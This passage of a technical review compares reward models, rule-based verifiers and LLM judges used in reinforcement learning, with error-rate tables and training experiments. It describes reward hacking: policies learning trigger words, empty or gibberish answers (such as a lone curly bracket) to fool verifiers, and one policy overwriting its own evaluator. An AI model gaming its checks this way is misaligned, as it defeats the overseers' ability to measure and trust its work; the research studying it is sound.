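| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 76.6% | 74.9% |
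| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 78.5% | 71.9% |

Based on these percentages, about 387 of the 750 responses were correct and 363 were wrong. At the loosest cutoff, 1, the reward model accepted about 355 of the correct responses and 168 of the wrong ones. At the strictest, 7, it accepted about 241 correct and 66 wrong. Raising the cutoff removed roughly 100 wrong responses but also more than 110 correct ones. The scores of correct and wrong responses overlap so much that no cutoff in the test eliminated the false positives, and more than one in five responses accepted at the strictest cutoff was wrong.

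The best rule-based checker accepted more correct responses than the reward model did at its strictest cutoff, 7 (68.4% against 62.4%), and no wrong ones, while the reward model accepted some. A developer who has a reference answer and a good checker would therefore gain nothing by switching to this reward model at that cutoff. At a cutoff of 1, though, the reward model rejects only 8.3% of correct responses, while the best checker rejects 31.6%, so the reward model must accept more than 70% of the correct responses that the checker rejects. Tao and colleagues cite this trade-off as a reason to combine the two in training, with a method they call HERO.

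The reward model also had higher overall accuracy than the other two rule-based checkers and the model-based verifier, even though all three had the reference answer. This is partly because Tao and colleagues chose problems that rule-based checkers handle badly. The Math-Verify library accepted only 38.6% of correct responses on these problems, but Huang and colleagues found that it accepted 88% to 95% on ordinary math datasets. The table compares the checkers on awkward answers. On a typical training set, the rules would have a much larger lead.

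The test was hard for the reward model too, because developers usually train math reward models on problems with easily checked answers, for which they can get reliable labels. Tao and colleagues tested whether such a model still works on other problems. Its recall stayed high, and a complicated answer format is less of an obstacle for a model that doesn't have to match the answer with a reference. But it accepted far more wrong answers than any of the checkers that had the reference.

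### The same reward model with almost no false positives

A second study of AceMath-7B-RM, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), found nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers held out 20% of each dataset to measure how often three reward models were wrong, so that they could correct for those errors in training. They counted any positive score as a pass and any negative score as a fail.

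| Reward model | Task | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K (grade-school math) | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K (grade-school math) | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | APPS (competitive programming) | 53% | 23.3% |

AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong responses here, but between 18.1% and 46.4% in the test by Tao and colleagues, depending on the cutoff. The cutoff can't explain the gap, because El Mansouri and colleagues set it at zero, which is looser than all four that Tao and colleagues tried. A looser cutoff accepts more responses, both correct and incorrect, so a cutoff of zero would have accepted at least 46.4% of the wrong ones among the 750 responses in the earlier test. The reward model must have given much lower scores to the GSM8K responses, both correct and incorrect.

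The most likely reason is that the researchers obtained the wrong answers differently. Tao and colleagues used wrong answers that three language models gave when trying to solve the problems. El Mansouri and colleagues took correct answers and changed numbers in half of them. In the divisibility problem, this might turn the correct solution into "50 + 20 − 10 = 63". A reward model can reject that line by checking the arithmetic, without evaluating the method. The solution that forgets the overlap and ends on 70 has no arithmetic error to catch. So the 2.0% figure mostly measures how well AceMath-7B-RM spots an altered number, a kind of mistake that a policy in training seldom makes.

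It is harder to explain why the reward model rejected 39.2% of correct answers. GSM8K problems are easy, so a reward model for math should recognise most correct solutions. Part of the reason may be the cutoff of zero, which has no special meaning for a score that only ranks responses. The style of the solutions may also matter. El Mansouri and colleagues appear to have used the dataset's own short, human-written solutions, while the other test used responses from language models. Neither study tested the reward model on both kinds of text, so these explanations remain guesses.

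The two studies differ more on which kind of error AceMath-7B-RM tends to make than on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Youden's index, which measures that separation, is 0.59 on GSM8K and between 0.44 and 0.51 on the hard-to-check problems. The best rule-based checker scored 0.68 on those problems, even though they were chosen to be hard for it. A developer who read only one study could easily conclude that the reward model is too strict or too lenient, depending on which study it was. Developers need to measure its error rates again for each kind of problem and each source of responses.

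The result for code has a similar weakness, since El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong programs by adding bugs to correct ones. These bugs were hard to spot, however, and RM-Mistral-7B accepted more than half of the altered programs, with a Youden's index of only 0.24. A reward model reads a program without running it, and a small bug, such as a running maximum that starts at zero, can leave the code looking normal.

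### Do reward models follow the reasoning?

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs to reward models and measured the effect on their scores. Removing the problem statement had very little effect, while changing numbers in the solution, disrupting the flow of its reasoning or cutting off steps had a large one. They found this across several model designs, datasets and tasks, and concluded that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and may be better at ranking responses than at checking whether the logic is valid.

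The most striking of these results is that the score stays the same when the problem statement is removed. Without the question about numbers from 1 to 100, nobody could say that 70 is wrong, since it would be right if the question asked for the number of multiples of 2 plus the number of multiples of 5. The score therefore can't depend much on whether the response answers the question.

Solutions often restate the problem in their opening lines, so a reward model may be able to infer the question from the response. This is only a partial defence of reward models, because the model would then be relying on the policy's version of the question and would miss any mistake that came from misreading it.

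These experiments are consistent with the low false-positive rate on GSM8K. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong math answers by changing numbers, and Xu, Dong and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to this edit, among others.

Process reward models score each step of a solution, not just the whole, and developers hoped that these scores would reflect the logic more closely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to maximise the score from a process reward model. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing kept the reasoning intact, that part of the gain came from the wording.

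The scores still carry information about correctness. In the test by Tao and colleagues, AceMath-7B-RM at its loosest cutoff accepted correct responses about twice as often as wrong ones, and the wrong ones were genuine attempts by language models. Reward models probably differ in how much of that information comes from following the argument and how much comes from features that usually accompany a good argument.

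### Judges that write out their reasoning

Language models that reason before giving a verdict can still accept many wrong answers, although working through the solution or finding the answer themselves might help them avoid some of these problems. Cai and colleagues tested one on MATH-500, and Gupta and Joshi report that it accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The rule-based checker in the same comparison accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi list the language model as a model-based verifier, but they also list the reward model AceMath-7B-RM as one, so the label doesn't show whether the language model had the reference answer.

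A false-positive rate of 33.6% is especially harmful on hard problems, where most responses are wrong. If only 100 of a policy's 1,000 responses are correct, then at these rates the language model accepts 84 of the correct responses and 302 of the wrong ones, so 78% of the responses it accepts are wrong. The rule-based checker accepts 90 of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran a much larger study of judges that had no reference answer. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each of the 15 models solved problems and judged solutions from all 15. The problems included 2,347 from math benchmarks, and the rest tested knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. A judge read a problem and a solution, wrote out its reasoning, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. As far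 as possible, each judge saw four correct and four incorrect solutions to each problem from each model.

Judges missed a larger share of errors as the model that wrote the solutions got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Zhou and colleagues restricted this comparison to problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the increase wasn't just due to stronger models failing on different problems. The pattern appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly every judge. It also held when they changed the judging prompt or used a far larger judge, Qwen3-235B.

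Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistakes models make. A weak model's solution contains contradictions or slips that a judge can spot. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, like the earlier solution that misses the overlap and arrives at 70. To check this, the researchers had another language model look for surface errors, and it found fewer in solutions from stronger models.

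Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o, a better judge, helped little when strong models wrote the solutions, because both judges missed most of the errors. When Zhou and colleagues discarded the solutions a judge had rejected, the share of correct solutions among the rest rose by at most about 10 percentage points for strong solvers. Using several judges also has limits. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

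Judges also reject correct answers, mostly on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, in data from Zhou and colleagues, judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. Another language model found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. This suggests that judges do work through the problem, and that their verdicts are less accurate when they can't solve it. AceMath-7B-RM's 39.2% rejection rate on grade-school problems therefore looks more like an effect of the cutoff or the writing style than of difficulty, although a reward model that gives only a score may behave differently from a judge.

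A judge without a reference answer accepts more wrong answers as the model it grades gets stronger. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers also do worse with stronger models, but by rejecting more correct answers. Since reinforcement learning is meant to make the policy stronger, a false-positive rate measured early in training may be far lower than the rate later on.

But Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models and did not follow one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how a judge's exploitable errors grow during reinforcement learning. They cite one related result, in which a fixed process reward model lost accuracy as the policy trained. They also collect studies in which LLM judges accepted empty or irrelevant responses.

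## Which errors damage training, and which only slow it?

Random errors mostly slow training, even when they are frequent. Lasting damage comes mainly from false positives that the policy can learn to produce, for example when a checker accepts any response that contains a certain word. A policy that learns to use the word can stop improving or lose nearly all its skill, even if the checker rarely made that mistake before training began.

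### How random errors weaken the reward

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Cai and colleagues assume that a checker accepts every incorrect response with the same probability, $\rho_+$, and rejects every correct one with the same probability, $\rho_-$. The average rewards are then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{correct}] = 1-\rho_-, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{incorrect}] = \rho_+$$

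The difference between them is $1-\rho_+-\rho_-$, which is Youden's index, $J$. The checker in the earlier example, with a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, has a $J$ of 0.85.

GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward. If a share $c$ of the responses is correct, that average is $\rho_+ + cJ$, and subtracting it leaves

$$\text{correct: } J(1-c), \qquad \text{incorrect: } -Jc$$

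With a perfect checker these would be $1-c$ and $-c$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. If 60% of responses are correct, the example checker gives correct responses an average of +0.34 instead of +0.40, and incorrect ones −0.51 instead of −0.60. The training signal is weaker but has the same direction, though it vanishes when $J$ is 0 and reverses when $J$ is negative. These are averages, so a correct response that the checker rejects still becomes less likely, and training depends on other samples to outweigh it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

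A developer who knows both error rates can undo the shrinkage. Cai and colleagues replace each verdict $r$ with $(r-\rho_+)/J$, which in the example turns a pass into 1.12 and a fail into −0.06. Correct responses then get an average reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The corrected rewards have to bypass GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the correction. The correction also makes individual rewards vary more when $J$ is small, and it works fully only if the errors are random.

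### Ranking checkers by J

$J$ measures verifiers and reward models on the same scale. The table shows $J$ calculated from the error rates that Tao and colleagues measured on math problems with hard-to-check answers.

| Checker | J | More frequent error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_verify (VERL) | 0.68 | Rejects correct responses |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 3 | 0.51 | Accepts wrong responses |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 5 | 0.50 | Both about equally |
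| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 1 | 0.45 | Accepts wrong responses |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cutoff 7 | 0.44 | Rejects correct responses |
| Model-based: general-verifier | 0.43 | Rejects correct responses |
| Rules: Math-Verify library | 0.37 | Rejects correct responses |
| Rules: math_reward (VERL) | 0.10 | Rejects correct responses |

If all these errors were random, the reward model would give a better training signal on these problems than three of the four checkers that have the reference answer. Even the strictest checker, math_reward, would give some useful signal, because its $J$ is above zero.

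The ranking doesn't show what kind of error each checker makes. The model-based verifier and the reward model at a cutoff of 7 have almost the same $J$, but the reward model accepts nearly three times as many wrong responses. The ranking also depends on a cutoff that GRPO wouldn't need.

$J$ also changes with the policy. Zhou and colleagues found a judge that accepted 83% of a strong model's wrong math solutions. Its $J$ on that model's solutions was at most 0.17, even if it accepted every correct one.

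### Testing the prediction on code

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument to a whole training run. They track $p$, the share of a policy's responses to a prompt that are incorrect. In their simplest model of GRPO it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether incorrect responses die out or take over. With any positive $J$, the theory predicts that the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect checker. At $J = 0.5$ it would need roughly twice as many steps.

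To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. They used groups of eight responses and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
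|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted. The evidence that noise affects only speed is weaker, because training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind. In practice, developers stop after a fixed budget, and many use a KL penalty. Rad and colleagues show that with such a penalty the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$, so extra training can't fully close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a fixed budget and a KL penalty. Those runs also lacked clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy, and adding it back recovered about 6 points in a short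 test.

### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

In Rad and colleagues' experiments, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$ of 0.3 (14.6% against 16.0%). They suggest that this supports their formulas for the late stage of training, but those formulas predict the opposite. In the formulas, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if there are some.

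GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better explanation. The next table shows the average difference in advantage between correct and incorrect responses in groups of eight, calculated with the GRPO formula.

| Share of responses that are correct | Perfect checker | 70% false negatives only | 70% false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.33 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
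| 90% | 2.33 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

On a hard problem, a checker whose only errors are rejecting correct responses gives out few rewards, so each rewarded response gets a large advantage. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong responses gives the few correct ones the same reward as many wrong ones. On an easy problem, the situation is reversed. The policy in this experiment solved fewer than one problem in five, so random false positives should do more damage than random false negatives. A policy that already solves most of its problems should be hurt more by random false negatives.

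### How much random noise can training take?

Some studies report that training tolerates many wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes $J$ 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python tasks in MBPP. With up to 20% noise, the average validation reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean run, and with 30% it stayed within about 2 points, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

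The effect of noise depends on whether it flips whole groups of verdicts or individual ones. The results above are for whole groups. In the same line of work, Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, probably because individual flips create reward differences between equally good responses. If all eight responses in a group are correct, flipping every verdict leaves the rewards equal and produces no update. Flipping one verdict gives that response an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

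Whether reward errors damage training or only slow it also depends on the policy. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Qwen models, by contrast, can improve even when rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the tolerance to reward errors reported in this literature may come from what the policy knew before training.

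### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real checkers make systematic errors rather than random ones. A math checker that can't convert degrees always rejects 45° when the reference is π/4, and a weak test suite accepts the same faulty program every time. Because these errors depend on what the response contains, a policy can learn to avoid or trigger them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the right answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested the trained models on 500 new questions.

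| Checker's error | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
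| Accepts any response with a programming-related word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered accuracy by a few points in most runs. At $J = 0.5$, false positives hurt Qwen more and false negatives hurt OLMo more, so neither type of error is always worse. False negatives should matter more at higher accuracy, and OLMo reached higher accuracy than Qwen. This explains only part of the difference, because Qwen also solved most problems by the end.

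Systematic false negatives did little harm, because the policies stopped using the rejected format. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues had the checker reject every correct answer written in English, so it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than usual.

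Systematic false positives were far more harmful. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every response earned the reward by about step 50. Rewards no longer differed within groups, so the policy had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stalled. The polite opening word had a similar effect. The programming-related word led the policy to write imitation code and invent a number as its output, and accuracy collapsed.

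$J$ doesn't predict Qwen's collapse from 20.6% to 0.6%. A checker that accepts a trigger word but never rejects a correct answer has a $J$ of one minus its false-positive rate. That can't be negative, so the theory for random errors predicts slower learning or, at worst, no learning. Measuring the error rate before training wouldn't have helped much either. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses by accepting only those on one side of the right answer, the initial false-positive rate fell but the trained policies got worse, especially OLMo. With a one-sided range, the policies appear to have learned to overestimate or underestimate.

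### When a trigger stalls training and when it ruins it

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a problem. Three are ordinary attempts, one of them correct, and the fourth is wrong but contains a trigger. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The correct attempt and the triggered response have the same advantage, but the ordinary attempts average −0.33, so the policy shifts towards responses that contain the trigger.

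What happens next depends on how good that kind of response is and how often the trigger appears before training. Egashira and colleagues measure response quality with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the trigger would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those responses are correct more often than others to the same problem. Frequency matters because reinforcement can only strengthen what the policy already writes.

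To test both, they picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses and trained a separate policy for each phrase, using it as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase that was rare and associated with worse answers died out before the policy could benefit from it. A phrase associated with better answers spread whether it was common or rare, and accuracy stalled once most responses contained it. The most harmful phrase was common and associated with worse answers, and it led the policy to repeat the prompt over and over without answering.

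Gupta and Joshi say the damage follows the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency, but these four runs don't fit that. The product is negative for both the best and the worst result, and positive for the two in between. The two factors are better read separately. Conditional advantage indicates the direction of the behaviour's effect, and frequency indicates whether the policy will find the behaviour in time.

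When the checker accepted the programming-related word only half the time, the policy never learned to exploit this flaw, and training was close to normal. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word, so the flaw had no effect. All of these results come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, although the pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

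### Why published results seem to disagree

Much of the apparent conflict in this literature arises because some studies examine random errors and others examine exploitable ones, and because studies use "verifier" to mean very different things.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges that marked rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions, rather than math or code checkers. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with a different judge for each run, and had three frontier models score the results. They then looked for an inexpensive judge that would have worked nearly as well as the best one. Gemma 4 26B came within 0.010 of the best score on average and captured 95% of the available improvement. It cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models, though no run trained on frontier-model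 grades. An even cheaper judge captured 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the full set of medical questions.

In the same experiments, a weak judge, LFM2 24B, pushed the 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting score. Two other judges agreed with the frontier models about equally well on hard medical questions, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.76. Gemma 4 26B produced one of the best policies, but Qwen3 8B graded a policy that was also Qwen3 8B, and that policy ended below its starting score. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues didn't test specifically for exploitable errors or run controlled repeats with different random seeds, so the cause is unknown, but a judge's average agreement clearly didn't determine the outcome. The study shows that a cheap judge can be good enough, but not how to tell in advance which one will be.

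At the other extreme, Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive. They replaced reference answers with wrong answers from a model. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These losses aren't wildly different from the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues lost on MATH-500 with 40% random flips, so the papers differ more in their conclusions than in their results.

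The noise also differed in kind from random flips. In the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers divisible by 2 or by 5, a common mistake gives 70 instead of 60. If the reference answer is 70, the checker rewards that mistake, which the policy was already likely to make. Random flips reward all mistakes equally, so training has no particular mistake to reinforce. Cai and colleagues propose correcting the gradient for the error rate, but this failed on these labels even with the true rates.

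Zhang studied natural false positives in code by training two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP tasks, with the same settings and five random seeds. One version was rewarded using the original, weaker tests and the other using the extra tests in MBPP+. After 400 steps, the version trained with the weaker tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 new tasks scored with extra tests, it was 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had preregistered this comparison with a limit of 1.5 points, and two other small models also stayed within that limit.

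These false positives were systematic, but the policy didn't learn to exploit them. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty programs. On the task with the largest persistent source of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training hadn't converged on a single exploit. A plausible reason is that a faulty program that passes the tests for one task gets no reward on the next, whereas a trigger word works on every prompt.

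The experiment was small, however. Even with the stronger tests, the policies gained only about 2 to 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for false positives to reduce. A loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half of that gain. A larger model trained longer on harder tasks might learn shortcuts that this one did not.

### Choosing between missed answers and false approvals

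This evidence favours a verifier that misses some correct answers over a learned reward that approves some wrong ones. A policy can't raise its reward by getting correct answers rejected, so those errors usually do no worse than waste samples or lead the policy to write its answers in a form the checker accepts. But it can raise its reward by writing more of whatever a reward model overrates. A reward model scores features of the text, and a feature that raises the score on one prompt will often raise it on others, so a policy can exploit these mistakes more widely than a gap in one task's tests.

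Gupta and Joshi list several cases where this happened with learned checkers:

- A 1.5-billion-parameter policy that trained on scores from a process reward model fell from 71.11% to 31.16% on GSM8K.
- Half of ten training runs against an LLM judge on MATH problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty responses.
- A policy also learned to fool a fine-tuned model-based verifier that had the reference answer.

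Rejecting correct answers still lowers performance when the training budget is fixed. A policy that Xu and colleagues trained with a rule-based checker reached 51.82%, compared with 54.46% when a small model restored wrongly rejected answers. If a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the policy learns nothing there. Policies can also exploit verifiers that test a proxy for the task, such as a logic checker that checked predicted labels but not the rule behind them. In another experiment, a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator did so in 99.9% of responses and solved 1.2% of the problems.

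Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers recommend optimising precision and others recommend optimising $J$. The choice should depend on whether the policy can influence the errors. If the policy can't, $J$ is a reasonable guide, and AceMath-7B-RM at a cutoff of 3 would provide a better training signal on hard-to-check problems than the Math-Verify library. If it can, the reward model's false positives may multiply during training, so the library's near-perfect precision matters more than its low $J$ suggests.

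An exact check can limit the damage even if it is impractical to use all the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checkers with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker once every ten steps, most of the runs that had stalled were only slowed. Preventing the collapse caused by the programming-related word took a perfect check every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

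## Can a reward model help where a verifier already exists?

Learned models can help a verifier in two ways, and the evidence for the first is much stronger. First, a model can recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejects and accept the correct ones, which added about 2 to 4 points of accuracy in several sets of training runs. Second, a reward model can rank responses that got the same verdict, so that the policy still learns something when every response in a group passes or every one fails. In the one study of this method covered here, combining the verifier and the reward model beat the better of the two alone by 1.7 to 9.2 points, but the method may not work in the way the study describes.

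Only the second method uses a reward model in the strict sense. In the other, the model that rereads rejected answers is given the reference answer, so it is a model-based verifier. The two methods are still alternatives to each other, because both are meant to compensate for correct answers that the rules reject.

### Rereading what the rules reject

In the earlier case, the reference answer is π/4, the policy answers 45°, and the rules reject that answer. The checker then passes both answers to a small language model, which judges them to be the same angle and accepts the response. If the policy had answered π/4, the rules would have accepted it and the language model would not have run.

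Running the rule-based verifier before the model saves computation and gives better verdicts than the model alone. Huang and colleagues tested this with Math-Verify and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier. On responses to DeepScaleR problems, Math-Verify accepted 93.5% of correct answers, the language model 77.4%, and the two together 96.8%. Huang and colleagues explain the model's lower rate by noting that small models can overthink simple cases.

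Out of 1,000 correct answers, the rules reject 65, and the language model restores about half of those. Only about 70% of the rejected answers it accepts are correct, but it checks so few responses that precision drops only slightly, from 0.995 to 0.986. On Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset, precision drops more, from 0.988 to 0.954.

### Does a second reader improve training?

Huang and colleagues then used such combinations as the reward. They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model directly with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and repeated the experiment on three datasets. In the table, "general-verifier" is the TIGER-Lab model from the earlier comparison of checkers, and "R1-Distill-Verifier" is the small DeepSeek model after they fine-tuned it to judge answers. The first two rows give average accuracy on six math benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science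 questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rules alone | Rules, then untuned DeepSeek model | Rules, then general-verifier | Rules, then R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | not tested | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | not tested | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Adding a model as a second verifier helped most on science questions, where Math-Verify accepts only 47% of correct answers, so the model had the most correct answers to recover. On DeepScaleR, using the untuned model increased training time by 25.7%. Training longer with the rule-based verifier alone didn't close the performance gap.

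Xu and colleagues got similar gains with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 159,000 examples to recheck rejected answers. TinyV replies "True" or "False" without reasoning first, and it increased the computation needed for training by only 6%. A version that reasoned before replying was too slow to be practical. These runs also used Qwen2.5-7B and produced the earlier comparison of 54.46% with 51.82%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in math, average accuracy rose from 57.17% to 59.97%.

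Almost all of TinyV's average gain for Qwen2.5-7B came from HardVerify_Math, the set of hard-to-check problems, where accuracy rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. On the other three benchmarks the changes were +1.00, +0.75 and −1.21 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved more evenly, gaining 6.4 points on HardVerify_Math and 4.8 on AMC, a set of contest problems. Xu and colleagues had also chosen training problems on which the rules were known to reject correct answers, so a developer whose answer keys contain only plain integers should expect a smaller gain.

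Recognizing correct answers that the rules had rejected also lets GRPO learn from more prompts. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the rules found no correct response for about 50% of prompts early in training. When language models rechecked the same responses, that figure fell to 35%. For the 15% of prompts that made up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but every response had received a zero, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

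StepFun, a large developer, has reported a gain of the same size. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 196 billion parameters whose training uses model-based verifiers for science and math problems. In a test on an internal model over 450 training steps, these verifiers did 2.0% better on average than Math-Verify alone. The comparison supports using a model to read answers, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of running rules first.

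### When the policy learns to fool the second reader

The fine-tuned R1-Distill-Verifier did worse in training than the untuned model it was made from, even though fine-tuning had raised its average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on answers that the rules had rejected.

To find out why, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade fresh responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the rewards from R1-Distill-Verifier and GPT-4o agreed until about iteration 450. Then R1-Distill-Verifier's reward jumped while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The rewards diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science questions. The table gives accuracy at each run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage. Even the best science checkpoint scored below the untrained model.

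The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or a long string of gibberish. In one case the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's whole answer was an opening curly bracket. The verifier interpreted the bracket as the start of a set containing 0.3, and treated a set with one number as equivalent to that number. The rules had already rejected the answer, but the cascade then passed it to the verifier, which was easier to fool.

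Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers on 471 problems by submitting 13 kinds of fake answer, such as empty symbols, gibberish, and sentences claiming that the answer is correct.

| Verifier | Fake answers accepted, average |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (fine-tuned, writes out reasoning) | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (untuned, writes out reasoning) | 12.3% |
| general-verifier (fine-tuned, writes out reasoning) | 7.7% |
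| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (untuned, writes out reasoning) | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (untuned, writes out reasoning) | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia (fine-tuned, verdict only) | 0.4% |

Size alone doesn't protect a verifier, since the 72-billion-parameter math model was about as easy to fool as a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The most robust verifier in the table gives a verdict without writing anything first. Huang and colleagues call such verifiers discriminative and suggest that they resist attack partly because they produce no chain of reasoning that a fake answer could disrupt.

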